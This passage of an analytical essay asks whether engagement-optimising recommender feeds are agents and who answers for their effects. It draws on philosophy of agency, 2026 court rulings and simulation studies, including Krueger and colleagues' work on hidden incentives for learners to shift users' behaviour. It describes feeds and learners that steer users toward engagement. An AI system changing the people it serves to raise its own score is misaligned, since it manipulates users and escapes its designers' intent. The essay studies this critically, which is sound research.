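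Philosophers and computer scientists have offered more principled accounts, and Daniel Dennett's is the most permissive. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. One can work from its physics, or assume that it will do what it was designed to do, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. One can also take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behavior can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is an intentional system, and being one is all there is to having beliefs. He applied the strategy to people, clams, chess computers, and even thermostats.

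A bandit that chooses posts easily passes Dennett's test, because anyone who supposes that it wants clicks and knows the user's tastes will predict most of what it shows. But the prediction depends on getting the goal right. Someone who supposes that it wants as many clicks as possible from this user will expect the feed to show B first, but the myopic learner shows A. Someone who supposes that it wants the next click will correctly expect A. On this account, Russell credited myopic rankers with the wrong goal, but treating them as agents was harmless. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett for readers interested in AI safety, recommends asking how useful it is to describe a system as an agent instead of arguing about whether it is one.

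Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned that comparison into a calculation. A device description gives a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly well. Each kind of description assigns a probability to the behavior that an observer has seen, averaged over the possible rules or the possible goals. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives:

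P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the behavior under the agent descriptions and M_d is its probability under the device descriptions. In the paper's tests, a triangle moved around a grid with four colored balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored the device description by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favored the agent description by more than 900 to 1. They also favored the agent description, by nearly 100,000 to 1, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

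A system can count as an agent under Orseau and colleagues' definition without planning. Their example is the policy network in AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Without search, the network only reacts to the current position, but "it wants to win" describes its play far more briefly than a list of its weights would. Their formula for agents also allows a discount factor of zero, so a system that pursues only the next click can qualify. It is less clear that a real feed does. "It shows whatever this user is most likely to click on" is a short description only for an observer who already knows what each user is likely to click on, and that knowledge is most of what the ranking model contains. A feed that always showed the same item would look like a device, because "always show item A" is already a very short description.

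The critics can find firmer support in the philosopher Patrick Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). Butlin started from Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts if it has learned to produce certain outputs in response to features of its environment. He objected that this would count AlexNet, a neural network that learned to label photographs, as an agent. He added that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it must be shaped by information about how outputs affect later inputs and must promote reward over a whole series of interactions.

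RL systems meet this requirement. One of Butlin's examples is a Q-learner that comes to prefer an action with less immediate reward, just as the far-sighted feed comes to prefer B. Butlin says systems for solving bandit problems are "not generally agents", because the situation they face doesn't change. A feed's users do change, but Butlin's point about AlexNet covers this case. Even if AlexNet's labels affected which pictures it received next, its training method could not detect the connection, so AlexNet could not learn to exploit it. The same is true of a ranker that learns from one post and one response at a time.

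This is close to the categorical line that the critics want, but it has the drawback that Butlin makes agency depend on a system's history. If engineers train a ranker by supervised learning to copy the choices of an RL recommender, the copy will show B before A and users will change in the same way, but on Butlin's account it will not be an agent. Anyone who cares about agency because of the harm it may do has little reason to treat the two systems differently.

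Other philosophers set the bar higher, at the ability to model consequences. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argued that RL systems in general have a minimal kind of agency, and that those that search forward through a model of their environment can act for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to form counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions as the essential property of an agent. Taken literally, that definition may not exclude every feed that does no planning, though it seems to. A click predictor estimates what would happen if the feed showed each post, which is a thin counterfactual model. A recommender that learned by REINFORCE need not contain even that, though it may be much better at steering people.

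*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), by a team based mostly at DeepMind, gives the account of agency that best fits this dispute. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly reduces the flow of water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would adapt if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price.

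The paper's main example is a mouse on ice in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right and ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this from repeated trials, the mouse will start going left. It makes a single decision and plans nothing, but it counts as an agent. So does a bandit that keeps learning, because it would switch to B if users began to click on B more than on A.

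Kenton and colleagues also distinguish a goal from a means by cutting a causal link and checking whether the system still adapts. The mouse responds to how slippery the ice is only because its position determines whether it gets the cheese, and it would stop responding if position made no difference. In the two-item feed, a learner with γ = 0.9 shows B first, but if B no longer affected the user's interest in A, retraining would lead it to show A. The myopic learner shows A either way. Both are agents by this definition, but only the far-sighted one uses the change in the user as a means. This test is a more general form of the counterfactual training test from the forum discussion.

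One of the paper's examples complicates this distinction. Everitt and others had proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from past clicks. If recommended content changed people differently, those clicks would be different, and so would the model and the recommender's choices. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system may still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

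That conclusion seems premature, at least for a myopic ranker. If we add a third item, C, which the user clicks on with probability 0.5, the ranker shows C. If many users then happen to see B elsewhere, they become more interested in A, and after retraining the ranker shows A. Its policy has responded to B's effect on people, although it never showed B in order to produce that effect. Responding to changed users is easier than giving up a click to change them, and only the second is good evidence of choosing a means. A myopic learner may still have hidden incentives to steer people, depending on how its engineers train it and select among versions.

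The accounts also disagree about a system that has stopped learning, as a ranking model does between one round of training and the next.

| Account | Contextual bandit | RL recommender trained on later rewards | The same recommender once learning stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Agent that seeks the next click | Agent that seeks clicks over time | Still an agent |
| Orseau and colleagues | Agent if a goal describes it better than a rule | Same test | Same test |
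| Butlin | Generally not an agent | Agent | Still an agent |
| Kenton and colleagues | Agent over a single step | Agent that can use changes in the user as means | Not an agent on its own |

Kenton and colleagues explain the last verdict with a thermostat. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. A feed is in much the same position. Facebook's hand-written EdgeRank formula could not have adjusted itself if photos had stopped drawing responses, but the engineers who wrote it could have changed the weight on photos the same afternoon.

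## The case that the agent is the company and not the algorithm

By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a feed that has stopped learning is an agent only in combination with the people who built it. Some critics would say that only the people act. Staff at Facebook or X choose engagement as the goal and decide how much a reply counts in the ranking and whether the next video plays automatically. On this view, saying that "the algorithm" spread a rumor attributes a human act to a tool.

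Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) made the general case in *Reframing AI Discourse*, though they wrote about robots and trading programs rather than feeds. They distinguish a computational artifact, which is a program plus any sensors and moving parts, from an AI system, which also includes the people who launch, monitor and use the artifact and the institutions they work in. They write that the artifact's behavior "is in the control of the humans that design them".

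Johnson and Verdicchio acknowledge that artifacts can surprise people. In one example, a program has to buy shares in the best company on the market, and two companies tie. The designers could make it ask its owner, choose the older company or draw a random number. With a random draw, nobody can tell in advance which shares it will buy. But they trace this unpredictability to what observers don't know, and they point out that the designers have already fixed its limits. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner may take an unpredictable path across the carpet, but it won't climb the wall.

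They say the same of programs that learn. Microsoft released a chatbot on Twitter that began repeating racial slurs it picked up from users. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that only the content of its tweets was unpredictable, since it never learned to use internet banking, and that more testing might have prevented the slurs. The example seems to count against them, because all the harm came from the content of the tweets. X's ranking software can also only select and order posts, and everything people fear from it could result from that.

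Johnson and Verdicchio are more convincing about where goals come from. Someone at X chose the weights, and someone at YouTube replaced clicks with watch time. Johnson and Verdicchio call the habit of overlooking these people and their decisions "sociotechnical blindness". They use it to answer the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who imagined a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and knocks over a child. Matthias thought that nobody could justly be held responsible, since nobody could have foreseen the accident. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that designers who gave the dog a goal of saving power and the ability to gallop should also have given it a goal of avoiding obstacles. That is reasonable for a household robot, but it is a lot to ask of people who design a feed, because they would need to list in advance everything it should avoid doing to billions of readers.

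### How much the engineers control

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in his essay on social media algorithms for the Knight First Amendment Institute, says he thinks engineers have very little control over the effects of their algorithms. He describes a platform as a complex system, whose overall behavior is often hard to predict from its parts. Adding a road to a network, for example, can slow traffic. A platform's parts include its ranking formula, app layout and moderation rules, as well as its users and creators, who keep adapting. American politicians became less civil online as they learned that uncivil posts got more attention. Narayanan therefore refuses to choose between saying that Twitter's algorithm rewards negativity and saying that people on Twitter are too negative.

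Small adjustments can also have disproportionate effects. In one of his simulations, a post reaches most of a network. Making users 10 percent less likely to see it barely changes its reach, but making them 20 percent less likely cuts it by a factor of ten.

Narayanan's main case is Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula. In 2018 it gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. Facebook realized in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. But it kept the weight on comments high, and divisive posts reliably draw comments. Narayanan thinks it quite possible that this change also backfired, though confirming it would require more internal documents.

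As a hypothetical example, suppose a like has weight 1, a comment has weight 15, and Facebook lowers the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5.

| Post | Like | Comment | Reshare | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family photo | 0.20 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Provocation | 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Provocation, reworded to draw comments | 0.03 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

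The new weight ranks the photo above the provocative post, as the engineers intended. Then the publisher rewords the post so that more people comment, and it returns to the top. The engineers didn't want this, and the software is doing the same calculation as before. A former social media producer for Fox News has described deliberately posting divisive content to get comments.

Chan and colleagues treat designers' limited control as a reason to speak of agency. Narayanan's account suggests caution about that inference. Planners can't fully control traffic either, and nobody concludes that traffic is an agent. Showing that a feed is an agent would require evidence that it pursues a goal, and its makers' surprise at its behavior is poor evidence of that.

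Narayanan may also understate how much control the engineers have. By his own account, Facebook trained models in early 2021 to classify posts as good or bad for the world, using answers from a survey of users. The first successful model suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one. The company compared versions by their effects on people and picked one that brought them back more often, which is a much clearer choice of means than anything a myopic ranker does.

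This gives the company view a basis in how the systems work, apart from any question of blame. In the cricket example, a myopic ranker never learns to show the introduction first, but an employee who noticed that people click on more highlights after seeing the introduction could add a rule that shows it to every newcomer. The users would change as they would under a far-sighted learner, but the employee would have chosen how to change them. Companies make many such choices by A/B testing, in which they give different versions to random groups of users and keep the one that does better.

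### Blaming the algorithm

If staff make these choices, they may find it convenient to say that the software did. Rubel, Castro and Pham call this "agency laundering" in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by analogy with money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with the income of an honest business. In their leading example, a university department chair wants to abolish a subject. She has the authority to do it herself but would rather not face the colleagues who teach it, so she appoints a committee of people she knows oppose the subject. When people complain, she says that the committee decided.

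On their definition, someone launders their agency when five conditions hold:

1. They are morally responsible for some domain.
2. They ensure that a process, person or other entity is part of the cause of what happens in it.
3. They ascribe to that entity, openly or by implication, morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. In doing so, they obscure how far they themselves are the cause.
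5. As a result, they fail to account adequately for events for which they are responsible.

The last condition exempts honest delegation. A chair who believes departments should be run democratically may hand the curriculum to a committee even though she can guess how it will vote. She owes her colleagues an explanation for setting up the committee, and she can give a truthful one.

Rubel and colleagues apply the definition to Facebook's advertising system. In 2017, ProPublica reporters found they could target an ad at about 2,200 people in an openly antisemitic category. When the audience was too small, the system suggested more categories to add. Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users had typed into their profiles, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company had "never intended or anticipated" such a use. Rubel and colleagues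 believe her but still call Facebook's response laundering, because the company had decided to sell ads with as little human labor as possible, and its response drew attention to the algorithm and away from that decision.

They judge two features of Uber's app differently, although both get drivers to work longer. One reminds drivers that they are close to an earnings target, and Uber says openly that it uses these reminders as an incentive. The other tells drivers when fares are likely to surge. Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, said the market, not Uber, set those prices, although Uber itself defines what a surge is. They count only the surge prompts as laundering. By the same reasoning, a platform that said "we reward return visits because they bring in advertising revenue" would not be laundering anything, however much harm its feed did, but one that said its feed simply shows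 people what they like might well be, if the statement hid the weights.

This is a weaker argument that algorithms are not agents than it may appear. The chair in the example launders her agency through a committee of professors, who are agents by anyone's standard. So a company could launder its agency through a feed whether or not the feed was an agent.

Rubel and colleagues also leave open whether a company has any responsibility beyond that of its individual members. If it has none, "the company did it" just means that particular employees did it, and the person who set the weight on comments may not have known which posts it would favor. If companies act in their own right, they can produce results that no employee intended, much as a ranking model can.

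### Blaming the user

In Meta's own account, users help shape what their feeds show them. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, published this account in 2021 as *You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango*. He objected to portrayals of people as powerless victims of manipulative machines, such as *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary in which engineers turn dials to manipulate a teenage boy through his phone. He conceded that companies should be franker about how their algorithms work and give people more control. City AM's *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed* reported that Facebook began letting users switch to a chronological feed and limit who could comment on their public posts, and quoted Clegg's warning against "the false comfort that we have simply been manipulated by machines all along".

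A ranking model learns from what each user does, so a person who never looks at politics will see less of it. But the company decides how much each kind of behavior counts. X's formula gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, even though someone who replies to an infuriating post to correct it has not asked for more posts like it. Platforms have also come to rely on responses that take hardly any thought. Narayanan gives the example of a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's advice about flu shots and lingers on an angry video, then regrets it later.

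Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* attacked the assumption that people are rational and free to make informed decisions. That reply to Clegg seems too sweeping, since people can be fallible and still have some say in what they watch. The chronological option is his best evidence, because a user who knows about it and stays with the ranked feed has made a choice of sorts. But that choice doesn't reduce Facebook's responsibility. Rubel and colleagues considered a similar defense of the advertising system, that users and advertisers had supplied the racist categories, and replied that we can learn little about Facebook's own responsibility from the wrongs of others.

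### Answering for an agent

Chan and colleagues quote a sentence about control to reject it, but they agree with its authors, Johnson and Verdicchio, about who should answer for the harm. They borrow the principal-agent relation from economics. A principal delegates a task without saying exactly how to do it, and the agent has different information and incentives. The principal can still be responsible for the result, as when a court holds an employer liable for negligent hiring after an employee hurts someone. So for Chan and colleagues, calling a feed an agent doesn't excuse Facebook. They also want scrutiny to extend beyond individual developers to the economic incentives and company culture behind their decisions.

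The comparison with employees is helpful but not essential. A carmaker can also be liable for faulty brakes, even though brakes aren't agents. Since companies can be liable for both employees and parts, we can hold Facebook responsible for its feed without settling which of the two the feed resembles.

Some critics still fear that talk of AI agency will help companies avoid responsibility in practice, even if philosophers don't intend it to. Chan and colleagues share this worry but think denying AI agency is more dangerous, because people who rule it out won't notice when they hand over decisions to software. They cite a survey about fictional AI robots in which most respondents did not regard the robots as moral agents and tended to hold the developers responsible. This is mildly reassuring, although the respondents gave their views without hearing arguments from a company's lawyers.

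Much of the disagreement over the word "agent" is about terminology. Johnson and Verdicchio themselves describe AI research as designing artifacts that can achieve a goal without a programmer fully specifying their course of action, which is very close to what Chan and colleagues call underspecification. The two papers also use "control" differently. For Johnson and Verdicchio, designers control an artifact if they have set the limits on what it can do. Chan and colleagues are concerned with unforeseen results within those limits. X's engineers have control in the first sense but only partial control in the second, and neither side needs to dispute this.

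People disagree about how well staff can predict what an objective will promote, and the answer affects what a regulator should demand. If staff can predict it well, a harmful feed is like a car sold with a known defect, and the regulator can insist on better weights before release. If they can't, even a well-meaning company has to keep measuring what its feed does and be ready to withdraw it. Facebook's record has examples of both. The 2018 reshare weight looks like an honest mistake, but when the company chose the weaker classifier in 2021, it had already measured the effects.

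Whether employees or the algorithm chooses the means depends on the system. If a myopic ranker carries out rules that employees chose for their effect on retention, an investigator should read the employees' memos and test results. But a learner trained on long-term rewards might find a way to change users that no employee had thought of and that would not appear in the memos. Facebook would be just as accountable, but an investigator who looked only at its employees' decisions would miss how the feed worked.

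### How US courts assigned the action in 2026

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman. She said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The federal law Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what other people post, and her lawyers focused instead on design features such as autoplay.

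In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) summarized the verdict as holding Meta and Google liable for designing their services to be addictive. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July and left their arguments for later filings.

Two developments in August left the larger legal questions open. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed about 2,400 similar suits to proceed but did not rule on Section 230 (Stanciuc, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, 2026). PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta then agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states. The settlement ended a trial before a verdict.

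The Los Angeles jury attributed the action to the companies, but it did not have to decide whether an algorithm is an agent. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. A company can be negligent in adopting a fixed rule, such as simple autoplay, which starts the next video and learns nothing. It can also be negligent in releasing a system that learns and pursues goals, so the verdict is compatible with any view of what the ranking software is.

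California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors feeds personalized from their past behavior unless a parent consents, and it limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube challenged the law, arguing that curating a feed is a form of free speech. They were claiming the feed as their own expression, which was nearly the reverse of Clegg's emphasis. On August 5, Judge Edward Davila declined to suspend the contested provisions while the case continues. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as calling a personalized feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He reasoned that a platform promotes cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because its board thinks well of cats. He contrasted this with a decision to ban posts about self-harm, which does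 express a value judgment.

That ruling is provisional, since Davila decided only that the companies were unlikely to win. Later in August he again refused to pause the law, as Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reported. The companies pressed the appeals court in September to block the law, and in October California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, urged it to uphold the restrictions. In his filing, quoted in MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026), he called personalized feeds "habit-forming, addictive".

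Davila's description of feeds as predictive modeling resembles the critics' argument that a myopic ranker only forecasts responses. But he was deciding whether a feed expresses a message from the company, and software could pursue a goal persistently without expressing anything. The mirror is also a doubtful comparison for a ranked feed. A company can reorder a feed by changing one weight, as with the holiday photo and the political jibe, while the user's predicted interests stay the same. A mirror also doesn't change the person in front of it, whereas Bonta defends the law on the ground that feeds form habits. Both men could be right, since a product such as a cigarette can be addictive without expressing an opinion.

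## Whether a myopic learner can still steer its users

A feed that optimizes only for the next click can still change the people who use it. The change may be a side effect of showing people what they already like. It may also come from an outer loop, a slower process (such as a series of A/B tests) that selects among versions of the feed by their results. If versions win because they change users in ways that raise later engagement, the loop is selecting those changes as a means to engagement, even though each version is myopic.

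### Change as a side effect

Suppose a user clicks on item A with probability 0.40 and on item C with probability 0.38. Each showing of A raises its probability by 0.02, while C's stays the same. A myopic learner shows A because 0.40 is higher than 0.38. It keeps showing A for the same reason, and after ten showings the user clicks on A with probability 0.60. The feed has changed the user a good deal, but the learner didn't choose A because of that change. It would have shown A all ten times even if the probability had stayed at 0.40.

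If C's click probability is 0.42 instead, the learner shows C every time and never encounters the drift. Ten showings of A would bring 4.9 expected clicks and ten of C only 4.2, but A's total passes C's only at the fourth step, and a myopic learner compares only the expected clicks from the next showing.

A myopic learner can still switch to A if it experiments. A bandit that occasionally shows items at random will raise A's click rate by accident. If it pools results from many similar users, the average click rate it has recorded for A passes 0.42 with the fourth showing to each of them, and the bandit switches to A. It gave up clicks to gather information rather than to change anyone, but it still ends up choosing the item that changes people. This happens only when showing an item raises that item's own click rate. The bandit would not discover the value of the cricket introduction, because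 that benefit is recorded as clicks on the highlights.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates the same process with more items. At each of 5,000 steps, a feed shows one user 5 items out of 100. The user's interest in each item shown changes by d if they click on it and by −d if they don't, where d is small and differs between items. If the user clicks with probability p, the expected change per showing is d(2p − 1), so when d is positive, the user's interest in an item they click on more than half the time tends to grow with each showing.

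The researchers compared five recommenders. One chose at random, and two were standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB. The fourth, the "Oracle", had access to the user's exact interests and showed the five items that ranked highest, which makes it a perfect myopic ranker. The fifth, the "Optimal Oracle", ignored current interest and ranked items by d, so it was the only one that picked items for their effect on the user. It moved the user's interests furthest from their starting point, by a wide margin, followed by the Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice.

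The gap between the two oracles measures how much choosing drift as a means adds to the drift that occurs as a side effect. The gap was large, but the side effect was substantial too. Under the Oracle and both bandits, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five, so an outsider who saw only the narrowing could not infer that the feed had aimed at it. Adding some random noise to the Oracle's ranking sped up the drift, because the Oracle then showed, by chance, items whose appeal grew quickly, much as the bandit had found item A. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

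The simulation can't show whether real people drift like this, because Jiang and colleagues assumed that interests can grow without limit. Even random choice moved the user, though slowly. A large enough steady supply of new items stopped the drift under random choice and both bandits, but not under either oracle. This result may not carry over to feeds, even though they get new posts every second, because an "item" in the model can also be a category, and new posts about politics don't make politics a new category.

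People's clicks can also change while their tastes stay the same. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, held the tastes of 100 simulated users fixed and varied how often the recommender retrained on their behavior. When it trained only once, similar users' choices temporarily overlapped slightly more than they would have with ideal recommendations. When it retrained at every step, the overlap kept growing without making the users any better off. This happened with all four ordinary recommendation methods they tried, and the users who benefited least tended to be those whose choices had become most alike. *T-RECS*, a simulation tool released in 2021, reproduced the finding from the published description alone. A log of these users' clicks would look like evidence of a preference shift,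 even though their tastes were held fixed.

A feed that accurately predicts its users' preferences may still have changed them. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024) analyzed a contextual bandit that assumes fixed preferences, paired with a user whose preferences move a little toward each item it shows. Under certain conditions, the user's preferences stabilize and the bandit's estimate converges on them, but by then the bandit has helped shape those preferences. The more closely it keeps to its current best guess, the more it can polarize users. Lankireddy and colleagues call such effects "unintended consequences", which seems right, since nothing in the algorithm represents them.

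In *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) divided the feedback loop in real feeds into three links: what people engage with affects what the feed shows, what the feed shows affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. They found some support for each link, often with small effects, but no study that measured the whole loop in real users. They also point out that the algorithm determines only the first link, while the others depend on psychology and everything else in people's lives.

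### Whether retraining runs away

The simulations make it easy to imagine that any feed that trains on its own effects must drift ever further. A field called performative prediction, which studies predictions that influence what they predict, gives reasons to doubt this. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), the main example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video. A high prediction partly fulfills itself, because the platform then displays the video more prominently. If the platform retrains on the resulting data, the next prediction is:

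next prediction = (s + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

Here s is the part of watch time that doesn't depend on the prediction, such as the effect of the video's quality. The number β is the strength of the feedback, and δ is a penalty that engineers can apply to large predictions during training.

If s is 2 minutes, the feedback strength β is 0.5 and there is no penalty, the predictions settle at 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4 minutes, whether the platform started by predicting 0 or 10. If β is 1.5, they grow without limit, but a penalty of δ = 1 makes them settle at 4 minutes again. Hardt proved that when the feedback is positive, a large enough penalty always makes the predictions settle. If β is the same for every video, the final ranking orders videos by s, regardless of how strong the feedback is or what the first model predicted.

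This is less reassuring if some videos respond to promotion more than others. By Hardt's formula, without a penalty, a video with s = 2 and β = 0.2 settles at 2.5 minutes, while one with s = 1.5 and β = 0.6 settles at 3.75. Retraining therefore ranks the second video higher, although people would watch it less if the platform didn't promote it. A myopic system can end up favoring the videos that respond most to promotion without searching for them.

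The basic model also has no memory. If the platform withdraws its predictions, watch time immediately returns to s, whereas a real change in a person's tastes lasts for a while. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that in the field's standard framework people respond to each model as if it were the first, which makes the problem closer to a bandit problem than to full RL. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) studies a version with memory, using the example of a music service whose listeners respond to the whole history of models the company has deployed. Hardt's result is reassuring about runaway predictions, but we can infer little from it about lasting changes in taste.

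### Selecting among myopic learners

The side effects described so far involved no selection for changes in the user. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how such selection can arise among learners whose own training ignores the future. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's input data caused by its own outputs. A news site can cause it by changing what readers click on, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The shift isn't always bad. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions should make collisions rarer.

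Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people often conflate when they say a system "has an incentive". An incentive for some behavior is present if the behavior would improve the learner's score. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance. A learner pursues the incentive if it does behave that way. When C is 0.42, an incentive to show A is present but hidden from a myopic learner that never experiments. Changing how the company trains the feed may reveal the incentive, even though the score stays the same.

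A learner can also fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the task is too hard or the training too short. So if nothing goes wrong in a complicated simulation, that is weak evidence that an incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests" so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with mean zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss at any single step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. This adds a little over 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the first number's variance from the expected loss at the next step, so it lowers the total loss over time if that variance is larger than about 0.25. A news site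 would be doing something similar if it made worse predictions today to make its readers more predictable tomorrow. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model a little at a time to reduce its present error, keeps moving the second prediction back toward zero.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
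|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the present step's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's by 1. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperation has the higher discounted total only if the discount factor γ is above 0.5, so a learner with γ = 0 should defect. A learner passes the test by defecting, because cooperating gives up present reward for later reward.

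Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners side by side. After every interval of T steps, PBT scores the learners, replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. In both tests, a learner's score was its performance on the last step of the interval.

Without PBT, the learners trained by gradient methods almost never failed either test. With PBT, they often failed, especially when the population was large and the interval was short. The prisoner's dilemma experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate, and short intervals give PBT more chances to copy it.

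In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a habitual cooperator scores 0, a habitual defector scores −0.5, and PBT copies the cooperator. A cooperator that switches to defecting scores 0.5 for one step, and PBT may copy it then, but from the next step it scores −0.5 and drops toward the bottom of the population. Each learner's own training still pushes it toward defecting.

An outer loop can reveal an incentive because it scores learners after their earlier actions have had an effect. To check this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward over the last T steps. Learners failed only when T was greater than 1. PBT had caused failures even at T = 1, which suggested that those failures had another cause as well.

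They found the other cause in a Q-learner with γ = 0 and no outer loop, which cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. The learner didn't observe its previous move and usually repeated it, so it mostly received −0.5 for defecting after it had defected and 0 for cooperating after it had cooperated. On average, cooperation therefore looked as good as defection. But the setup was contrived. The researchers gave the learner an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without this help, it always learned to defect.

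The same confusion could still occur in a feed. If a feed mostly shows a reader politics, most of its data about political stories will come from someone who has just seen a lot of politics. If that exposure makes the reader more likely to click on political stories, the recorded click rate will be higher than it would be after a break, and the feed will overrate politics. A ranking model that takes the reader's recent history as an input can avoid this mistake, and large feeds commonly use such histories.

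Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping. It moves learners among copies of the environment, so when one learner sacrifices reward, the next to arrive gets the benefit. This reduced failures almost to the level without PBT in both tests, although with 10 learners and T = 1, learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It also stopped the Q-learners from settling on cooperation.

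### The simulated news site

The third experiment is closer to a feed. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender picks an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something according to their interests. The user then becomes more interested in whichever type of article was on top. They also become more likely to return if they like the top article, and less likely if they don't. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the next click.

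Changes in the users are therefore built in and occur with or without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested whether PBT would increase them. They ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, each with 20 learners. Every ten steps, PBT copied the learners that predicted clicks most accurately. With PBT, accuracy improved sooner, and users' interests changed earlier, faster and more. The mix of users also changed faster, typically collapsing to a single type within a few hundred steps.

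An accurate recommender shows users their favorite topics more often, which in this simulation changes the users faster, so more drift doesn't by itself prove that PBT selected for drift. Krueger and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the amount of change at equal levels of accuracy. PBT was associated with less change than ordinary training below 60 percent accuracy and more change above it. This pattern supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because accuracy in this simulation is partly a result of the change in users. The pattern also appeared reliably only in settings where the mix of users started out roughly even and changed faster than individual interests did.

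Context swapping didn't work here. With PBT it had no significant effect on how fast or how far the users changed, and without PBT it mostly made learning harder. The researchers think this is because the copies of the environment diverge, so a recommender that has adapted to sports fans may be switched to people who only want politics. Real groups of users also differ, so context swapping would probably have the same problem outside the laboratory.

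### Whether A/B testing is an outer loop

A/B testing, which Krueger and colleagues don't discuss, has the main features of the process they describe, since it selects among versions of a feed by their results. If those results are measured by how often people return, each version gets credit for the later effects of what it showed earlier, which myopic training leaves out.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a way to state the difference. Let φ be the model now in use, θ a candidate to replace it, and D(φ) and D(θ) the data that users produce under each. Risk is the expected loss. The candidate's loss after deployment is:

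Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

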